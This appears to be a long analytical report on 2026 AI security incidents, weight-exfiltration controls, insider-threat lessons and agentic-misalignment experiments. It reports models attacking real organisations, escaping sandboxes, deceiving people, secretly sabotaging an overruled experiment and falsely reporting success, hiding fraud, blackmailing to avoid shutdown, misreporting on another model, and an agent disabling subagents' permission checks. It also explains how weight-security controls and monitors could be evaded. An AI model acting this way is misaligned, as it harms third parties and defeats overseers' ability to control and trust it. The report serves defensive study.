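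The August practices were written for cyber evaluations, but the October cases show that this scope is too narrow. Haiku 4.5 is not one of Anthropic's strongest models, and contacting the police required no hacking. Any evaluation that gives a model a browser and a live connection can affect people outside the test.

### How newer models behave in a replica

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see whether its other models would do the same. In the capture-the-flag version, the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Another AI system simulated the internet and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. A second set of scenarios used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could complete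 only by probing or breaking a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

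Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved greatly on Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises. But on the capture-the-flag task, they did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both of which had attacked real organisations. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an outlier on that task rather than part of a steady downward trend, though the sandbox figures do show a fairly steady decline.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences between models. The simulation encouraged misbehaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often a real task would combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that behaves badly only in simulations it recognises might behave well in reality, but it might also mistake reality for a simulation, as happened in two of the original incidents.

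Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated task's stated scope in 82% of runs, so stating the scope may not be enough to keep a model within it. Anthropic suggested in July that clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That now looks too optimistic, at least for Mythos 5.

A third simulation copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face, including a message board with notes from other agents. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated company. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs. Anthropic had made the necessary exploits easy, so these results reflect the models' willingness to attack rather than their skill.

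### Operational failure or alignment failure

Anthropic has changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that people had set up the test badly and the models had acted more or less as asked. In August, it blamed both its security practices and the models. In September, it still regarded the open connection as the immediate cause, but found that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for a narrow task.

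Considerable evidence supports the operational explanation. Anthropic had given the models false information, asked them to attack something and set no boundaries. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network. The models also responded to clear facts. When Anthropic added one line stating that a host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route for publishing the package in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

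The strongest reason for Anthropic's change of view is that less blunt evidence had a different effect. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The model then noted that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. If a mistaken belief had been the whole problem, correcting it should have changed the behaviour.

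The July account also presented it as reassuring that the research model had stopped once it recognised a real company. But when the model was restarted from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, which suggests the original stop was luck. If each further stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, since 1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 0.43. If its decisions were correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

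AISI's case is harder to attribute to a false prompt, because the internet access was intentional. Mythos 5 nevertheless invented identities to deceive a maintainer. AISI accepts that its design choices contributed, and has not determined how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. OpenAI describes its own incident as misaligned behaviour in an outlier situation that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

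A training decision at Anthropic was part of the cause. While developing Mythos 5, the company had a few early training environments with impossible tasks, where the model earned its reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version with these environments and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls removing the environments a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and included a wider set of such environments. The resulting model's typical score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale where 10 is worst.

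The two explanations are compatible, and the large differences between models in identical simulations suggest that both are needed. How a lab labels the failure still affects what it does next, because sealing the network is enough only if the failure is purely operational. If the model is also at fault, the same tendencies will remain in the next misconfigured test and in the coding agents that a lab can't seal off at all.

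## Keeping the weights from leaving

Claude models broke into real organisations over an open internet connection during tests, but they could not reach their own weights because Anthropic ran the tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. A lab can't recall a stolen copy of the weights, so it protects them separately, in addition to securing the sandbox.

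### Where the copies are

During training, the current weights are in the memory of the training cluster, and the lab regularly writes checkpoints to storage so that it can resume after a fault. These checkpoints also include running averages that the training process keeps for each weight, which can make them several times larger than the weights alone. A thief who only wants to run the model needs to copy only the weights.

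To offer the model to users, the lab copies the weights to inference servers, the machines that run a finished model. A large model doesn't fit on one AI chip, so each copy is split across a group of chips, and a popular product needs many such groups. Labs spread these groups over cloud datacentres in different regions to be near customers and to use whatever capacity they can get. Researchers keep further copies for experiments or to train other models.

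Every copy of the weights adds machines to patch, accounts that can read the files and suppliers whose staff can touch the hardware, and a thief needs to reach only the worst-protected copy. In 2024, RAND advised keeping all copies on a small number of controlled and monitored systems, which is much easier for a research model than for a product with millions of users.

Restricting who may use a model doesn't reduce the number of copies of its weights. The public Claude Fable 5 and the invitation-only Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, as ai.rud.is notes, so every server running Fable 5 also holds the weights of Mythos 5.

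### Outsiders, employees and the model

An outside thief has to break in, find the weights, gain permission to read them and move them out. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls spread across these steps. An employee may already be past most of these steps, with a valid login and a plausible reason to open the files.

A model attempting self-exfiltration also starts inside the lab's systems. A coding agent may have many of an employee's permissions, while a model in a sandbox has few and must first get out. Once its weights are out, the model still needs somewhere to run. A large model needs a group of expensive chips, which a state probably already has but the model would have to rent or hijack. Anthropic calls this danger "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation".

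All three have to read the weights and then move a very large amount of data. Controls on those two steps work whoever the thief is, whereas controls on logins mainly stop outsiders.

Someone who only wants to use a model may not need its weights. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 needed only a key to Anthropic's interface. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of their access from an outside tip. Anthropic could then cut them off because the model was still on its own servers.

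### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report classifies weight security as a "blocking intervention", along with sandboxing and code review, and treats after-the-fact monitoring separately. According to ai.rud.is, an appendix lists ten controls. The table gives the usual purpose of each and the kind of theft it should hinder most, though Anthropic may apply some of them more narrowly.

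| Control | Usual purpose | Hinders most |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Cap how fast data can leave | All three kinds of theft |
| Two-party approval for access to weights | Stop one person or account from opening the weights alone | Employees, and agents with one employee's permissions |
| Binary allowlisting | Let only approved programs run | Outsiders who bring their own software |
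| Hardware security keys | Require a physical device at login | Outsiders with a stolen password |
| Device authorisation | Accept only known computers | Outsiders |
| Cloud storage location restrictions | Limit where stored data may go | Employees and models copying data to an unapproved place |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities | Make powerful logins expire quickly | Outsiders and models with a stolen session |
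| Network segmentation | Keep an intruder in one part of the network from reaching others | Outsiders, and models that have left a sandbox |
| Central monitoring with anomaly detection | Flag unusual activity | All three |
| Network source policies | Refuse privileged operations from unapproved locations | Outsiders and models using stolen credentials elsewhere |

The listed controls work best against an outsider with a stolen password. Several of them check that a request comes from the right person on the right machine, and a coding agent an employee starts on an approved computer may pass those checks without trying to deceive anyone. Segmentation, two-party approval and the bandwidth limit probably matter most against the lab's own model.

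Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and, as ai.rud.is points out, did not identify which six. The redaction is reasonable because a list of weak points would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders able to tell what the controls are for but not how well they work. Anthropic claims protection only against attackers less capable than states and sophisticated insiders.

In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to require two-party approval for access to model weights. An employee who needed the weights would confirm the request on a hardware device, give a reason and get another employee's approval. Access would be temporary and limited to the permissions the task required. The plans also called for mandatory review of production code. Without that review, an employee who couldn't open the weights directly might change a program that had access to them.

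A second approver is of little use if people approve requests out of habit, and they will if requests are frequent. Anthropic planned to reduce the number of requests by giving researchers tools that worked without direct access to the weights. Protecting against the model also requires both approvers to be people. If staff let agents handle approvals for them, copies of the same model could both make and approve a request.

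The 2024 plans applied binary allowlisting to endpoints, such as staff laptops, where a company can list the software it trusts. This keeps unfamiliar programs off the laptops of people who can reach the weights. Sandboxes need other protection because they are meant to run code that a model has just written, which no list of trusted software can fully cover.

The same plans included decoys, including fake model weights. No legitimate task should involve opening such a file, so an alert from one is unlikely to be a false alarm. Decoys work equally well against an outsider, an employee and a model, provided they look real. They aren't among the ten controls in the August list.

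### What a bandwidth limit buys

Egress bandwidth limits restrict how fast data can flow out of the secure environments that hold model weights. They exploit the difference in size between the weights, which are huge, and a model's legitimate output, much of which is text. A thousand words of English take up roughly six kilobytes. In 2025, Anthropic singled out these limits as more specific to model weights than its other controls, which other security-conscious organisations already used.

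Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, about what a trillion weights need at one byte each. The time to move them is the size divided by the rate:

- At 1 megabyte per second, 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.
- At 100 megabytes per second, 10^12 ÷ 10^8 = 10,000 seconds, or under 3 hours.

These numbers are illustrative. Either limit only delays the theft, so its value depends on how quickly the lab notices and cuts the connection. If responders need an hour after the first alarm, the thief gets another 3.6 gigabytes at the lower rate, or 360 gigabytes, more than a third of the model, at the higher one.

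Even 11.6 days may not be enough time to stop a transfer. OpenAI's agents regained internet access at 00:06 on July 8. OpenAI describes no attempt to copy weights, but a one-terabyte transfer that started then and ran at 1 megabyte per second would have finished at about 13:53 on July 19. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs came at 12:03 that day, and responders began stopping them at 17:37, more than three hours after the transfer would have finished.

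A steady flow of data over that many days should look suspicious to anyone watching for it. OpenAI now applies exfiltration detection and volumetric detection, which flags unusual amounts of traffic, to its approved network connections. Such alarms complement a rate limit because they should help defenders discover a theft sooner, while the limit is still slowing it.

The limit protects the weights only if the lab meters every route out. A lab may overlook some routes, as OpenAI did with its package store, so before choosing a rate it has to find out how data leaves each place that holds a copy of the weights.

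Legitimate copying makes this harder. To move a model to a new cloud region, the lab has to send the whole file from one protected environment to another, which would take the same 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second. The lab therefore needs an exception for such transfers, and anyone who can grant or fake one is as dangerous as someone who can open the weights. The lab would need fewer exceptions if it kept fewer copies in fewer places.

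Bandwidth limits also don't protect small secrets. In July, agents copied the package store's signing key to an outside site. Sending a key of a few kilobytes takes a few thousandths of a second at 1 megabyte per second. The credentials that give access to the weights, and many of the written ideas behind the model, are small enough to be sent out just as quickly.

### Protecting weights while the model runs

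Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. At that point, someone with administrator rights over the machine may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the hardware set aside an area of memory that even the machine's administrator and hypervisor cannot read.

The server starts with encrypted weights and no key. Its hardware measures the loaded software and signs the measurement, a step called attestation. A separate key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, it sends the key into the protected area, where the server decrypts the weights. A thief who copies the disk gets only encrypted data, and a server running altered software doesn't receive the key.

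RAND recommended confidential computing for weights in 2024. The same year, OpenAI called for AI chips that would let weights stay encrypted until they reached the chip itself. By then, Nvidia had extended the technique from ordinary processors to its H100 AI chips. The August list of Anthropic's controls doesn't include confidential computing, but that doesn't rule out its use. The corresponding list in Anthropic's February report was headed "Notable security controls", which suggests that these lists are not exhaustive.

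The technique would help most where a lab rents machines from suppliers that it doesn't fully trust. It would also help against a model that had become administrator of an inference server's host, as OpenAI's agents did on July 19 with the machine hosting the package store. But it doesn't protect the weights from the approved software itself. The weights would still be exposed to any employee, or any agent with an employee's permissions, who could change that software or the list of approved versions, so those changes also need two-party approval. The machines still need guards and locks, because researchers have repeatedly broken such protections on ordinary processors, in some cases by attaching equipment to the machine.

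### OpenAI's quarantine of its research model

OpenAI had to secure the weights of a model that had already attacked another company. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, and its technical report gives these dates for what followed:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 23 | OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model's family, and staff had reported all its workloads shut down |
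| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model, and to models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI shut down another checkpoint from the family, which it had found after the lockdown and which had seen little traffic |

OpenAI then isolated the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the "available copies" from their original research locations and began rekeying the checkpoints. Rekeying normally means re-encrypting data with new keys and retiring the old ones. This protects the stored files even if one of the secrets that agents read on July 19 could have unlocked them, but it cannot protect a copy that someone has already taken along with the old key.

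The weights were dangerous even if nobody stole them, because any researcher who started a copy would have been running a model with the behavior it had learned in training. OpenAI now allows models back into use one workload at a time, with conditions on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review.

The most useful detail for other labs is that on July 29 OpenAI found a checkpoint that could still run, nine days after it knew that its models were involved and six days after the reported shutdown. A rarely used checkpoint is easier to overlook than a busy model and can sit forgotten on a server for weeks. A lab would do better to keep a register, starting before any incident, of every checkpoint, where its copies are, and which later models came from it.

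OpenAI does not explain what it still had to stop on July 25 if all the family's workloads had ended by July 23. It may have been the derived models. It is also unclear whether the quarantine covered the model that took over the research cluster on July 19, a separate model from the same family as Astra.

### How likely a model is to copy itself out

Anthropic has published the most detailed reasoning on self-exfiltration. OpenAI's technical report describes controls to keep data from leaving but does not estimate how likely a model is to try to take its weights. Anthropic treats self-exfiltration as one kind of harm by misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) and gives one rating for the whole category.

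That rating rose from "very low but not negligible" in February 2026 to "low" by August. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. ai.rud.is attributes the increase to "low" mainly to the AISI runs in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets, and adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

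The April assessment considers separately whether a model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed. On whether it would try, Anthropic argued that earlier models would have shown warning signs if they had been steadily pursuing dangerous goals, and that it trained Mythos Preview in much the same way. It also searched its training environments for any that rewarded seeking power or resources, and found none that scored highly. The misbehaviour it did see served the task at hand, and running on someone else's computers would do little to improve a model's score.

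The comparison with earlier models is the weak point. Anthropic gave it less weight because Mythos Preview was a larger step up from its predecessor than previous releases had been. A model that had decided it could not risk detection would also show no warning signs. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because they were poor at hiding what they were doing.

Mythos Preview did not have permission to manage access controls, but its work inside the company gave it the chance to take most of the actions that worried Anthropic. Anthropic's argument about whether an attempt would succeed therefore depends on monitoring and security, not on a lack of opportunity. Anthropic also admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the model's development, and said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

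The August report treats irreversible harm separately, with self-exfiltration as one of its two main examples. The distinction matters because Anthropic's argument about reversible harm relies on repetition. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, a model would have to think about the harmful plan so much that monitoring would catch it at least once. But if a model has already copied its weights out, catching a second attempt doesn't help. Anthropic concludes that catastrophic harm of this kind is likely to be mitigated if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts. If the misalignment is severe, spans many situations and has gone unnoticed, Anthropic calls mitigation only "somewhat likely".

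Mowshowitz disputes even the weaker claim, because a company that has missed such a problem is unlikely to have guarded against it. He also rejects the argument that Anthropic could limit the harm after a model escaped. More practically, he objects that Anthropic ran tests with an open internet connection for months and noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review.

That objection is a serious one, but the open connection was on machines kept apart from the weights, where Anthropic was presumably watching less closely. Much of the disagreement is about whether models can hide what they do. Anthropic thinks current models mostly can't, and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if it were wrong about this. A well-enforced bandwidth limit makes its position somewhat safer, because a model that can disguise a few commands would have to hide its activity for days to copy the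 weights out. The limit doesn't protect against a model that keeps itself running inside the lab without approval, since those weights never leave.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

No theft of a frontier model's weights from a lab's own systems appears to be publicly known. The best-known leaks involved copies that the developer had deliberately given to someone else and that its own storage controls no longer covered. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model.

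The absence of a known theft is only weak evidence that the controls work. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice, and a state that had obtained them would have good reason to keep quiet. Even if the lab did find out, California's law doesn't require it to report a theft that hurt nobody.

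## Limiting access as one would for an insider

An employee or an agent can misuse access to read code, stop jobs or change systems, as well as to steal the weights. Banks, armies and nuclear plants had this problem with their staff long before AI labs had it with their models, and researchers have studied what went wrong.

### What research on human insiders found

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has collected data on insider incidents since 2001. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) bases 22 recommended practices on more than 3,000 cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. It defines an insider threat as the potential for someone with current or past authorised access to use that access, deliberately or not, in a way that harms the organisation. Because the definition doesn't require malice,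 it fits a model that does damage only to get a better test score.

One of their cases shows that removing an insider's own login does little if the insider has created others. A retailer dismissed a network engineer who had already created a remote-access token for a nonexistent employee. A month later, the engineer posed as that employee and persuaded the IT department to activate the token. Several months after that, the engineer used it to delete virtual machines and mailboxes, which cost the company more than $200,000. OpenAI's agents also created accounts of their own when they took over the package store in June 2026.

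Bunn and Sagan (2014) wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* for managers of nuclear sites but took most of their examples from elsewhere. They found that organisations that see their staff as a carefully screened elite tend to assume that the danger is outside. In 1984, after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, Indian officials strengthened the guard at Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's home against an attack from outside. Gandhi rejected a suggestion to move Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, and that October two of them, a long-standing favourite and a recent addition to the guard, killed her.

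Organisations also explain away warning signs. US Army Major Nidal Hasan defended suicide bombers to colleagues and superiors for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Yet his formal evaluations were all positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, and Hasan was about to move to another base. When investigators found emails between Hasan and a suspected terrorist, an official read the evaluations and concluded that the emails were research. Two offices each believed that the other was watching for further messages.

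Anthropic had a similar problem, with far lower stakes. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the model kept training in those environments for longer than it should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### What carries over to a model

The usual defences against insiders either limit what a person can do or influence what the person wants to do. Those that limit access mostly work on models too.

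| Measure | Why it works on people | How it applies to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Nobody can misuse access they don't have | Works regardless of motive, but is hard to set for open-ended tasks |
| Separation of duties and two-person approval | A dishonest employee needs a colleague's help | Works if a person holds one of the roles; copies of a model may make the same choice |
| Short-lived credentials | A stolen login soon expires | Works, but agents can do a lot before it expires |
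| Background checks | Past conduct gives some guide to future conduct | A new model has no past; tests are a partial substitute |
| Pay and good treatment | Contented staff have less reason to do harm | No clear equivalent |
| Fear of punishment | Staff can lose their jobs or their liberty | No clear equivalent; a test run ends whatever the model does |

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. Gardner and colleagues warn that employees who change jobs often receive new permissions without losing the old ones. A coding agent may change tasks many times a day, so its permissions should belong to the task and end with it. At OpenAI, by contrast, many unrelated workloads shared one package-store credential. Gardner and colleagues add that staff can easily get around a separation of duties that exists only as a policy. An instruction in a model's prompt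 is likewise only a policy, unlike a permission that the system enforces.

Two-person approval has weaknesses even with people. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to open the vault together. They kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both to help. The closest equivalent for an agent is a planted instruction that hijacks it. If two agents have to approve a request and both read the same file containing such an instruction, one attacker may control both approvals.

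Copies of a model may also cooperate without any outside pressure. Gardner and colleagues expect employees to be less willing to commit a crime when they must involve someone else, and in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies made up only about 10% of insider crimes. Models may not have that reluctance, judging by the hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. A permission granted to "the coding agent" may go to thousands of copies running at once, which work at all hours and can pass on what they find.

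Background checks are unreliable even for people, according to Bunn and Sagan, because they miss warning signs and because trustworthy staff can change or come under threat. A lab can examine a model more thoroughly than any employer can examine an applicant, by running it through the same situation thousands of times. But the model may recognise the test, and the result may not hold for the next checkpoint. Testing can help a lab decide how much access to give a model, but it can't replace limits on that access.

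The lab has one advantage over an ordinary employer because it can often read what the model is thinking, while a human insider's plans usually become visible only through actions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the most advanced models it studied early in the year relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work.

### The agent that deleted other jobs

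An accident at Anthropic shows how these measures would work in practice. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI, and its automated review of past activity did not cover it either.

The agent started several subordinate agents with their permission checks switched off, because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. These checks normally stop a coding agent before it takes certain actions. One of the subordinate agents then deleted many jobs, which was how Anthropic discovered what the agents were doing. The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

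Least privilege could have prevented the accident. If every agent had its own identity, and the cluster let it delete only jobs started under that identity, the mistaken command would have failed. Requiring a person's approval for large deletions would have given someone a chance to notice the mistake. Screening the model for bad intentions would probably not have prevented the accident, since Anthropic's best explanation is an honest mistake.

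The old instructions resemble the leftover permissions that Gardner and colleagues describe. Someone had presumably switched off the checks for a reason, and the exception remained after that reason no longer applied. The safest rule is that no agent can start another with fewer restrictions than its own, regardless of its instructions. Anthropic now has controls that it thinks would very likely have blocked the bypass, but its automated review still doesn't cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters.

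### Reducing standing access

Standing access is permission that someone holds even when they are not using it. The alternative is temporary access for one task, which Anthropic planned in 2024 for its model weights. Its 2026 cuts to standing access also covered systems that hold customer data, but it has not published how many accounts it removed or how many remain.

Anthropic also either runs its most autonomous agents in a sandbox or has a classifier check their actions. An automated reviewer examines changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. This review matters because an agent that can edit the code may be able to give itself unauthorized access.

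Agents work fast enough to use even short-lived credentials before they expire. In the Hugging Face attack, agents shared stolen production credentials 26 minutes after the first exploit. Anthropic limits powerful cloud logins to an hour. If the stolen credentials had expired an hour after the theft, other agents would still have had 34 minutes to use them. An intruder who controls the machine can also steal the replacement credentials. Expiry helps most with keys that agents leave behind for later runs, like the signing key that still worked at OpenAI six days after its theft.

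Tight limits slow legitimate work, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that very detailed ones can interfere with an organisation's business. Tight limits can also encourage evasion. Bunn and Sagan cite a security specialist's estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful, and note that staff tend to ignore rules they consider senseless. Anthropic has caught its models working around broken permission checks to finish a task. A lab that removes access therefore needs to give both staff and agents a working way to request it.

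On October 10, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published a proposal to apply insider controls to every advanced model that a company uses (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, though he does not regard models as malicious. He therefore wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to be outside the model. Under his proposal, no model should check its own work, and audits should not depend on the model under review. He also calls for tamper-proof records, constant testing and an emergency brake.

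Nadella summarises the idea as separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". This separation is easier for a company that buys a model than for the lab that makes it. A customer can keep the model away from its access system, but a lab's own agents help write the code that runs the lab, possibly including the code that decides who has access. The lab would have to keep its agents from changing the access code, or have people review every change to it.

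Human insiders remain as much of a concern as before. US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the engineer of secretly installing a recorder to capture conversations about the company's technology. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

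*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports, citing the criminal complaint, that OpenAI staff found the recorder on September 30 behind a television in an executive conference room that the engineer allegedly had no authority to enter. The complaint also alleges that the engineer had used a workplace productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives worked.

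If the allegations are true, limits on access to weights would not have helped, because the target was conversation. Least privilege would have to cover rooms as well as accounts, and also tools that search company information on an employee's behalf. Those tools can quickly assemble facts that seem harmless separately, and an agent with the employee's permissions could ask them the same questions.

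### Experiments on models that work against their employer

Access limits are justified even if models only make mistakes. How strict they need to be depends partly on whether a model would knowingly act against the organisation using it, behaviour Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. In 2025, it reported simulations in which models from several companies took harmful actions, including blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the blackmail tests.

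*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in new situations. An AI auditor played the people and systems around the model, and another model classified what happened in each run. In the sabotage scenario, the tested model worked as a research agent at an AI lab. It had objected to an experiment on another model, and the project's leader had overruled it. In the fraud scenario, a company founder asked the model to help hide a payment. In the disclosure scenario, a lab was about to publish a misleading safety result.

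Each model had 20 runs per scenario. The table gives the number of runs in which a selection of the models took each action.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Interfered openly without permission | Tampered with records to hide fraud | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
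| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Almost all the secret sabotage came from one model, but open interference was common. The fraud results matter because a dishonest employee who would once have needed a colleague's help may now get it from an agent, which weakens the separation of duties.

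The individual runs are more useful than the totals for designing access controls. In one sabotage run, the project leader had responded to Gemini's objections by restricting its right to post in a discussion channel, but Gemini could still write to a storage area that the training job used. The job did not check whether the files there matched the approved ones. Gemini substituted files that made the experiment do nothing, then reported that the run had succeeded.

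In an earlier version of the disclosure scenario, the controls blocked Claude Opus 4.5 from emailing outsiders or posting in a channel shared with other labs. The model then gave a hesitant junior employee the evidence and helped her write a post for that channel. It warned her of the risks and told her she didn't have to act, and its concern was legitimate within the scenario. But the controls restricted only the model's own account, and the employee, who had wider access, made the disclosure for it.

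Lynch and colleagues also tested whether one model would report honestly on another. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds and asked whether Sonnet had complied, so the correct answer was always "no". When the prompt said that a "no" would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said that a "yes" would lead to that training instead, the rate was 16.7%.

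A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7% under the original warning, mostly because the model stopped giving a usable answer. With the looser definition and an explicit option to decline, its error rate was 4.4%, though Claude Sonnet 4.6's was still 26.7%. An approved way to refuse seems to work somewhat like the complaint procedures that Bunn and Sagan recommend for staff. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the original test, but the transcripts showed a Claude model defending values that Claude models tend to hold. A lab that uses one model both to do sensitive work and to approve it should expect the two copies to share objections as well as mistakes.

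### How much contrived scenarios prove

Critics can reasonably object that these situations are artificial, and Lynch and colleagues concede much of this. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so the rates don't predict how often agents misbehave at work or show which company's model is safest. With only 20 runs, a result of 11 is also compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74%, and a result of zero with a rate as high as 16%.

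The models may have been role-playing. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether it was role-playing. Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate in the 2025 scenario rose from zero to about 7%.

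The experiments are therefore most useful as a list of permissions to check. A real lab can find out whether an agent can write to files that an approved job relies on, and fix that access without knowing how likely the agent is to exploit it. The experiments are weaker evidence that a current model would secretly pursue its own aims. In the real incidents of 2026, the models mostly broke rules to finish a task.

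METR, which gave little weight to artificial demonstrations, reached a similar view of agents' motives. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become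 considerably harder to remove within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

OpenAI's agents in July were not a rogue deployment in this sense, because OpenAI had started their runs. It had not authorised their message board, however.

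## Watching runs, stopping them and investigating afterwards

OpenAI's staff saw the agents' unauthorised message board weeks before agents used the board's successor to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents accessing the internet against the rules. Monitoring tools then raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, but only the last led OpenAI to shut ExploitGym down.

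### Three alerts at OpenAI

On June 27, a security tool inside the research environment flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond. Intruders do this to map a network, but so do models in a hacking test. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The diagnosis was largely right, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

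OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One likely difficulty is that hacking looks normal during a hacking test, so responders have to know what the test permits before they can judge an alert. The decision proved harmful. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store only the day before, and OpenAI's first confirmed case of agents running commands on the store's server dates from June 29.

The July 5 alert came after the store's outage. This time responders treated the event as a break-in and rebuilt the store. But the leaders of detection and response still missed the significance of the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

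The third alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, was for unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems from accounts belonging to the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. Agents did much of their damage to the research cluster in that time. According to OpenAI's event table, they read 956 secrets at 14:43, gained root access to the machine the store ran on at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48.

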